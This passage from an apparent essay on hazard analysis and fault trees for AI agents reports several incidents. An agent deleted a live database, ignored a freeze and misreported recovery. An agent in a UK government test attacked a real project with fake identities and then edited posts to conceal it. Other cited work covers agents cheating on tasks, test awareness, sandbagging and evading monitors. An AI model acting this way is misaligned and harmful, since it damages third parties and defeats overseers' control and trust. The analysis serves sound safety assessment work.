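The reach is the hardest column to fill in. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that in a chemical plant, the target could be the signal leaving the computer, the valve, the flow through the valve or the reaction further down the pipe, and each choice reveals different consequences. Similarly, in the settings file that the company sends to its boiler controllers, the agent's target is both a line of text and the boiler pressure in every school that bought a controller.

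One suggested way to estimate the worst damage is to imagine that a hostile person has taken over the AI and is using it to do as much harm as possible. The estimate depends on which safeguards the analyst expects to work. For a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, the estimate could range from one lost day of production to harm to millions of people. For the agent's access to customer records, it could range from an hour's work to the $4 million cost of rebuilding them, depending on whether anyone has checked that the backups work.

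A boiler engineer goes through the valves and asks in what state each could leave the boiler. The same question about the four tools gives these hazards:

- **A1:** live data or settings are wrong or missing, and the company cannot restore them in time
- **A2:** a program that people or machines rely on contains a change that nobody has checked
- **A3:** confidential data or a misleading message is in the hands of someone outside the company
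- **A4:** payments that nobody authorised are under way
- **A5:** the employee in charge has a false picture of what the agent has done

The list omits the power to delete records because the agent needs it to do its job. A5 arises because the employee relies on the agent's own messages, not because of any one tool.

### The deletion of a production database

A case in July 2025 combined A5 with what at first looked like A1. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on his social media posts, that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes to the live system. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, he had repeated this instruction several times, and the agent also reportedly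 produced fake data and false test results.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. Vanlightly writes in a blog post that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described the function he needed. The loss would have been permanent if he had believed the agent.

Most of these details come from the user, and nobody has published a full technical investigation like the one that followed the radiotherapy accident in Panama. Two features are still clear enough to use. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still carry out the deletion. An engineer would not count a "do not open" sign as a safeguard on a valve that anyone can turn. The false statement about recovery was more dangerous than silence would have been, because it discouraged the one action that could limit the loss.

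Fortune adds that the agent, when questioned, admitted running unauthorised commands, but this is weak evidence about the cause. Williams and Yampolskiy advise scepticism towards plausible explanations that an AI gives of its own behaviour. They compare such explanations to those of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. In experiments, one hemisphere confidently invented reasons for what the other had done. An investigator should rely on the log of commands instead of the agent's account.

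### The attack on a software project

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gave agents a security exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It left their internet access open so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), seven models made 122 attempts at such exercises, and in 10 of them an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

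In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

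Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI concluded that it acted as it did to complete the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits, but it also went outside those limits in runs without the error. The institute had not thought it necessary to forbid the agents to use the internet in this way. It cautions that the conditions were unusual and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

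These runs were not fully independent, which matters when calculating a rate from them. Each took place in its own isolated environment, but one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

#### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access produced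 the responses to the model's commands.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added statements. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm.

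Testing what a model says about a rule does not test its control over its actions, though an assessor could easily take correct answers as evidence of safety. A boiler attendant could likewise recite the pressure limit perfectly and then leave the valve shut.

The researchers also collected 15 kinds of faulty argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Such reasoning can also mislead a program that monitors it. In a similar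 incident at Anthropic, such a monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the reasoning made the actions look justified.

#### Rates for eight models

To find out whether the incident was an isolated case, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason in its reasoning when it stopped |
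|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not work out how to carry out the attack, so a more capable version or an easier target might produce a different result. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped for the right reason, but the newer Anthropic models also noted that they might be in a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos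 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of the test. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs the model stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

All these rates come from hacking exercises, in which a model has a reason to think about attacks, so they are not estimates for an agent that looks for lost orders. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the findings matter beyond testing because people increasingly let models carry out long tasks without supervision. That is a good reason to run similar tests on ordinary office work, where the targets and incentives are different.

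### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, published results closer to office work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent might cheat by tampering with the program that scores it, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should respect.

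Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so the order of the best models may depend on a few runs, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be explained that way. A company's choice of model therefore affects its risk considerably, even if the permissions stay the same.

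One of Gray Swan's examples could have happened at the company with the lost orders. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent had succeeded by the most obvious measure, because the storage had more free space. On the hazard list, this is A1 for the other team and A5 for the employee in charge.

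UK AISI found the same tendency in its own security tests, where it classed actions as cheating if they went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit prohibition. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its counts as minimum figures because its automated monitor can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and, when asked afterwards, called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The two organisations define cheating differently, so their rates are not comparable. Neither rate measures harm, since an agent can cheat without damaging anything.

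### How an agent differs from a faulty valve

A relief valve can stick open, stick shut, leak or move too late, and an engineer can list these failures on half a page. The tool "run a command" has no such list, because the agent writes the command. The delete function worked for Lemkin's agent, but the agent used it when it should not have. The analyst therefore has to ask what the agent could do with a working tool.

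This also changes the meaning of the worst-case estimate. Williams and Yampolskiy treat the damage a hostile person could do as an upper limit that accidents will rarely approach. As evidence, they report finding some degree of malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. In the UK test, however, the agent did what a hostile person would have done, although nobody had asked it to attack the project. The upper limit deserves more weight for an agent that can search for a way around obstacles than for a program that merely malfunctions.

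#### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Checking permissions one at a time also misses hazards that come from combining them. Suppose the company lets the agent read customer records so it can find lost orders, and send messages so it can ask suppliers about deliveries. Both permissions are reasonable, but if the agent pastes a customer's medical order into a message to a supplier, it causes A3 while using each permission as intended. Most steps in the attack on the open-source project were also things programmers do every day, such as opening accounts, proposing changes and commenting on proposals.

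A boiler with two valves, each either open or shut, has 2² = 4 combinations, and an engineer can examine them all. An agent that chooses one of four tools at each of 50 steps has

4⁵⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

possible sequences, even before anyone considers what it writes in each command. Nobody can go through these. An analyst can still examine the 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of tools, and several of them lead directly to the hazard list:

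- Reading a database and then sending a message can move confidential data out of the company (A3).
- Changing a settings file and then running the update service can send an unchecked pressure limit to the boilers (A2).
- Spending money on a rented server and then running commands there can take the agent's work out of the employee's sight (A5).

An analyst who examines tools in pairs will find only the shortest routes to a hazard. To find a longer route, such as an agent copying records into a report on Monday and sending the report on Thursday, the analyst has to follow the data instead of the tools.

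#### Harm in pursuit of the assigned task

Unlike a stuck valve, an agent may be doing its job when it causes harm. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test.

Khlaaf's distinction between system requirements and safety requirements explains why an ordinary performance test misses such cases. A system requirement states what the users want the system to do, and a safety requirement limits the harm it may do in the process. For a self-driving car, one system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross into a lane if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system that does what people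 intended as a safe one. An agent on the company's servers could fully meet the system requirement "find out why orders are getting lost" while breaking the safety requirement "do not change a live record unless a tested copy exists".

A task's difficulty can thus cause a hazard. If an employee sets a task that the agent cannot complete with its permitted tools, the agent can reach the goal only by a forbidden route. Unlike a locked valve, an obstacle in software may not hold against an agent that keeps trying other routes. An analyst should therefore list impossible, contradictory or badly specified tasks among the causes, along with wrong settings and missing copies.

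### Component methods and systems methods

These differences affect the choice of hazard analysis. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered whether established techniques would suit agents that AI companies use internally, and set most of them aside. Fault trees trace an accident to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. FMEA is of little use when the danger comes from how components interact. HAZOP assumes a process whose steps have a clear intended function, and does not allow for something that works against that intention. Carlucci and colleagues preferred methods such as STPA, which also suited the chatbot.

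The two main cases support this reasoning to different degrees. In the attack on the open-source project, an FMEA of the agent's tools would have found nothing, because each tool worked. The older methods are better suited to the deletion of Lemkin's database, because it had a clear triggering event and a HAZOP team that applied the guide word "more" to the function "change records" would soon have arrived at the deletion of all of them. Khlaaf also considers FMEA unsuitable for AI models, but still accepts it for hardware components within a wider analysis. The agent's surroundings contain many parts that can fail in ordinary ways, such as a disk that holds the only copy of the records or a switch that should cut the network connection. FMEA is still worth using for those parts, even though it does not suit the agent.

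### The 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models

In 2022, before agents were common, Khlaaf and four colleagues at OpenAI made the first serious attempt to adapt the military standard MIL-STD-882E to such systems. Their hazard analysis framework covered language models that write code. At the time, these models mostly suggested code to a programmer, who decided whether to run it.

They mainly changed the definition of harm. In the version of the severity categories that Khlaaf reproduced in 2023, Catastrophic harm includes death and significant loss of systems or assets. Critical harm includes manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may injure people physically or mentally, as well as serious errors that affect many individuals. The original standard left unclear whether losing the customer database counted as harm. It now does, because the loss of an asset counts even if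 no hardware breaks.

The categories became less precise in exchange, because words such as "significant", "moderate" and "negligible" replaced the military standard's dollar amounts. Two assessors could therefore place the loss of the $4 million database in different categories without either being wrong. A company could solve this by adding its own dollar amounts to the table before starting the assessment.

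Khlaaf later identified a more serious weakness. The framework's general sources of hazards, which included the application, the system's design and legal oversight, were too broad to lead an analyst to particular hazards. The category "system design", for example, doesn't help an analyst work out which hazards the software agent presents. It was also unclear how to assess a model with a great many uses.

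### Assessing an agent within an operational domain

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that developers of general AI models should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use instead of first trying to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. Similarly, engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities also certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

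To describe a domain, the assessor fills in five categories: the application, the people involved, the vector (the part or interface through which a hazard arises or spreads), any protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Each hazard then gets a row with these fields. For the wrong pressure limit, the row might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: the agent can write to a shared settings file |
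| Hazard | The boilers' pressure limit is too high |
| Trigger | The agent edits the file while looking for an unrelated fault |
| Application | Safety-critical systems and infrastructure |
| People | The employee who set the task; the schools that use the boilers |
| Vector | Software infrastructure, distribution of updates |
| Protected characteristic | Age, because most of those at risk are children |
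| Assets | Physical: boilers and buildings |
| Possible effect | A boiler bursts |

The assessor grades the risk, proposes precautions and grades the risk again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains. The form's application field is useful because it shows that an office tool is working on safety-critical equipment. But an assessor will record this only after finding out where the settings file goes, so they still have to trace each permission to its final effect.

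The approach also helps to interpret test results. A rate measured in a hacking exercise applies to the domain of hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence of how far their findings extend to other situations. A company that defines its domain first can see that it needs tests with orders, suppliers and live databases.

#### Where general-purpose agents strain the idea

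The number of combinations is a practical problem. Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the categories and consider how they interact. The published lists contain 8 main kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of assets, which for a single application gives

8 × 19 × 7 = 1,064

combinations before anyone considers the vectors. Most will be empty or trivial, but someone has to decide that. A car manufacturer can spread this work over millions of identical cars, while a company of 30 people that uses an agent for accounts, contracts and server maintenance would have to do it three times for itself.

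A general-purpose agent can also change domain in the middle of a task. While it looks for lost orders, it may read a supplier's contract, issue a refund and edit the program that sends out boiler updates. In Khlaaf's list, these actions fall under law, finance and safety-critical infrastructure. Companies buy such agents largely because they don't have to specify the steps in advance, so a description of the intended task is little help in predicting which domains the agent will act in.

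Most seriously, writing down a domain does not keep the agent inside it. A self-driving car can check that it is within its domain by measuring rain and looking up whether it is on a motorway, and it cannot build new roads. The UK institute clearly intended the domain to be the simulated network, but the open internet connection led out of it. The replays suggest that an agent's own judgement of the boundary is unreliable, and that its errors are not random. In all the faulty arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues collected, the model counted the maintainer it was attacking as part of the exercise.

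These objections count against defining the domain by tasks, but much less against having a domain at all. A company can instead define it by permissions: which servers the agent can reach, which records it can change, whom it can write to and how much it can spend. Such a domain is short enough to write down, and it applies to every task the agent might receive. Other software can also enforce its boundary, so the company does not have to rely on the agent's interpretation of it. The tool table is then the first draft of the domain, and a new credential requires a new assessment, even if the employee's instructions stay the same.

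Some permissions are hard to assess this way. An assessor can completely examine the domain of an agent that can change only one table in one database. But if the agent can also send messages to anyone on the internet, its domain includes everything the recipients can be persuaded to do, and the assessor again has to predict how people will respond to what it writes.

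## Calculating failure probabilities with fault trees

A company that has listed everything its software agent can reach still doesn't know how often the agent will do damage. Engineers often estimate this frequency for a boiler or an aircraft by drawing a fault tree and combining the probabilities of the causes in it. The same method gives a figure for an agent in a few minutes, but finding reliable probabilities to put in the tree is much harder.

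### A tree for a destroyed database

The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, here "the software agent destroys a live database", and works down to its causes. Suppose the company has put two safeguards between the agent and its databases. An automated check examines every command, and an employee has to approve the commands that pass. The company then loses a database only if three things happen during the same task:

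- The agent issues a destructive command (1 task in 1,000).
- The automated check misses it (1 such command in 100).
- The employee approves it (1 in 10).

These figures are invented for illustration. An AND gate joins the three events because the loss requires all of them. If they are independent, meaning that none of them makes the others more or less likely, the analyst multiplies:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

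That is one destroyed database per million tasks. If all the copies of the agent that a supplier has sold together carry out a million tasks a day, they will destroy one database a day on average.

Each event can have its own causes. The agent might issue the command because it misreads the task (6 in 10,000), because a file it opens contains hostile instructions (3 in 10,000) or because its settings specify the wrong server (1 in 10,000). Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. Because the probabilities are so small, the analyst can add them, which gives the 1 in 1,000 above.

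Even with rough figures, the tree helps compare improvements. Halving the employee's error rate would halve the losses, while correcting every wrong server name would reduce them by only a tenth.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Now suppose the automated check is a language model much like the agent. It tends to misread the same situations, so it misses half of the agent's own errors. The employee sees a plausible command that has already passed the check, and approves 80 per cent of what arrives. These figures are also invented. The tree is the same, but the result is different:

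1/1,000 × 1/2 × 8/10 = 4/10,000

At a million tasks a day, the customers lose 400 databases a day instead of one.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct in both cases if each one is the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. If the check misses 1 in 100 commands when tested on an assortment of dangerous commands, it would be wrong to assume the same rate for the commands this agent issues by mistake.

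A formula shows how much of the damage correlation alone can do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two checkers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose errors have the correlation ρ:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With error rates of 0.01 and 0.1 and a correlation of 0.2, the probability that both miss is about 0.007, seven times the figure for independent errors. This probability can't exceed the smaller error rate, 0.01, so correlation between the check and the employee can multiply the losses by at most 10. The rest of the factor of 400 arises because each safeguard misses more of this agent's errors than its average error rate suggests.

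Both safeguards have been measured. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands.

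The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the two had been independent, they would have refused about 16, so the hardest commands for the check were also somewhat harder for people. The company in the example, if its safeguards performed like these, would have this result:

1/1,000 × 116/1,053 × 110/116 ≈ 1/10,000

That is about 100 databases a day. Most of the difference from the first calculation comes from human approval, which stopped few dangerous commands and became less effective during a session. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so even one employee's error rate is not fixed.

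The experiment probably still understates the problem of shared weaknesses. The vendor wrote the dangerous commands, so the results don't show how well the check catches the agent's own mistakes.

### Programs written by separate teams

One way to avoid shared weaknesses is to have different people build each safeguard. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more fail on only about 3 inputs in a million.

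Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version passed 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program.

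Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. The statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Students who had never met had made the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student who used this angle forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their result might not extend to other problems. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

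In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

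Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures in the million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. An engineer who assumed independence would have overstated the benefit of voting more than a hundredfold.

The anti-missile specification is only one programming problem, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, the figure fell below 30 per cent. Using different models is therefore better than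 asking one model several times, but it does not make the failures independent.

### Different models with the same errors

Models that check other models' work have similar problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

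Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts everyone. The 60 per cent can't go straight into a fault tree, since it doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at once. But such agreement can make a check fail, because a checking model that would have made the same mistake as the agent will approve the mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever the majority of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation of 0.391 into an equivalent number of independent votes:

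9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8 per cent. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Such readings would not explain the whole result, because the shortfall remained large after Kohli adjusted for each pair's difficulty.

Choosing a checker from a different company, as is often suggested, may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having pairs of models judge the same claims and reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading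 the models it rose slightly. In their formula, this share also depends on each model's error rate, and a checker that makes different mistakes may also make more of them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which examined AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

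Some designers are much more optimistic. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes giving each step of a task to several agents and letting them vote, with a target of 3.4 errors per million. It calculates that eleven agents, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, could meet the target even with a correlation of about 0.99. Its own model of correlated errors shows otherwise. In that model, a correlation of ρ means that all the agents share the same result in a fraction ρ of cases, so with a correlation of just 0.01 the error rate is at least

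0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 500 per million. The mistake is in the algebra. The paper's formula for the highest tolerable correlation actually gives the lowest tolerable share of cases without a common error. The correct limit is below 0.00007, which no experiment with language models has come close to.

### Whether an AI system's failures have a probability

Khlaaf would object to the fault tree whether or not the failures are correlated. Fault trees come from hardware engineering, where engineers know how often parts fail at random, but she treats all software failures as systematic. She considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks the attempt does not help uncover the design faults behind accidents.

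However, a systematic fault can still have a frequency if the conditions that trigger it occur at random. All the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs were systematic. One program failed on 269 of the million random inputs, and it would probably fail about as often on another million drawn in the same way. But the frequency depends on the inputs as much as on the program. Suppose the software agent deletes the wrong database whenever the live copy and the test copy have nearly the same name, and 1 customer in 1,000 names them that way. The supplier will measure a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 for this task, although the true rate is 100% for customers who use such similar names and zero for the rest.

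Braband and Schäbe argue that a learned model makes errors at a statistically predictable rate, so engineers should count its errors against the budget for random failures, which normally covers only hardware. They require training data that represent the environment in which the system will work, and an assessor who can analyse the model. They demonstrate the approach with a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number with a known distribution. Nobody has a comparable statistical description of the tasks a company might give a general-purpose agent.

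#### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A frequency is also a poor estimate of probability when someone is searching for inputs that cause failure. Suppose 1 hostile text in 1,000 gets past the automated check. An attacker who finds one such text can send it to every customer, and the probability of a miss then stays close to 1 until the supplier changes the check.

Anthropic therefore limits its claims about its own figures. After the company strengthened its check, the safety firm Apollo Research tested it on artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against using the 7 per cent as the miss rate in real use. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so they are harsher than ordinary traffic, but a determined attacker could invent harsher ones.

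#### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in tests than in use, unlike a relief valve, which behaves the same way on a test bench as in a boiler. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. The problem has continued with newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

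A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the measured error rate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and makes no destructive errors in those, but makes one destructive error per 1,000 tasks that it takes to be real. The tests will show 1 error in 10,000 tasks, and the rate in use will be ten times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

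A model could also hide an ability by deliberately performing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A fault tree input that depends on such tests needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way outside them.

### How many tests a low rate requires

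Suppose the supplier overcomes all these problems and can produce tests that exactly represent real tasks. It wants to show that the agent, the check and the employee together lose at most one database in a million tasks. If the true probability of a loss is *p* per task, the probability of getting through *n* independent tasks without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

Statisticians usually ask for 95 per cent confidence. The supplier can then rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value is the solution of

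e^(−*np*) = 0.05

which gives *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a supplier whose system completes 1,000 tasks without a loss can claim a loss rate of 3 in 1,000, but no lower. Claiming a rate of one in a million takes three million tasks without a loss. One million would not be enough, because a system with a failure rate of one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million tasks without a failure. If one loss occurs during testing, the supplier needs about 4.7 million tasks.

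Using the fault tree, the supplier could test each part separately and, if none failed, support the figures of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 with 3,000, 300 and 30 trials. These 3,330 trials could replace three million only if the three events are independent, and testing the parts separately provides no evidence about that. Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same criticism of programs written by separate teams in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

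When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how many trials were independent. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newer models with the automated check switched on. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/720, or about 0.4 per cent. But the evaluators tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. If attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are only 72 independent trials and the limit is 3/72, or about 4 per cent. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the 72 scenarios.

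Software can accumulate experience faster than machines can. Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest safety integrity level and 300 million for the highest. A single machine would need about 34,000 years to reach the higher figure. Agents that carry out a million tasks a day complete three million in three days. The supplier would want to run those tasks on copies of databases, because if 4 in 10,000 tasks destroyed a database, customers would otherwise lose about 1,200 during the test. The supplier would also have to restart the count after each change to the model.

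The advice chatbot may answer even more messages, but its developer can't use them in the same way. Unlike a lost database, harm from a reply is hard to notice, so the developer rarely learns which trials were free of failures.

#### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on the tasks where failures are likely. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 involves clearing out old data, and the agent never destroys a database during any other kind of task. The supplier then needs to test only the dangerous kind. If 3,000 such tasks produce no loss, the limit for them is 1 in 1,000, and the limit for all tasks is

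1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The saving depends entirely on other tasks being harmless. An agent that deletes a database while looking for lost orders would not appear in the sample.

Developers can also make tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from a simulated deployment, based on the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. Real traffic contains tasks that a tester would not think of, and such a simulation may give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. However, this simulation reflects the work of one company's staff, and other customers may set different tasks. In a later note on its alignment tests, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

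### Using a probability that nobody can confirm

The engineer who argued in the online discussion that AI is ordinary software thinks measured error rates and redundancy are enough. Designers of control systems multiply failure probabilities, then add parts or use better ones until the system's failure probability meets its target. For an AI component, they would use the error rate from many tests, such as millions of simulated driving miles. The engineer expects that rate to hold in use if nobody alters the model, the simulator is realistic and the real inputs resemble those in training.

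These are reasonable conditions for a model that reads a pressure gauge. A supplier can freeze the model, photograph the gauge in every kind of light and measure how often the reading is wrong. A general-purpose agent rarely meets the condition about inputs. Redundancy doesn't make up for this, because separate models often fail together.

In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson argues that engineers should stop pretending that probabilistic estimates of safety "have anything to do with reality". She says the methods are more than 50 years old and suited simple systems made only of hardware. Most assessments still count only random hardware failures and treat them as independent, although modern systems also contain software and people who make complex decisions. She doesn't think simulation solves the problem, because it covers only the situations that someone thought of. Autonomous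 cars have still had accidents on real roads after billions of simulated cases.

Her criticism applies to the database tree, which leaves out a simple route to the loss. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that skips requests for permission. Suppose a quarter of the tasks in the example run in such a mode, with neither the employee nor the automated check. Those tasks alone lead to a loss at the rate of

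1/4 × 1/1,000 = 2.5/10,000

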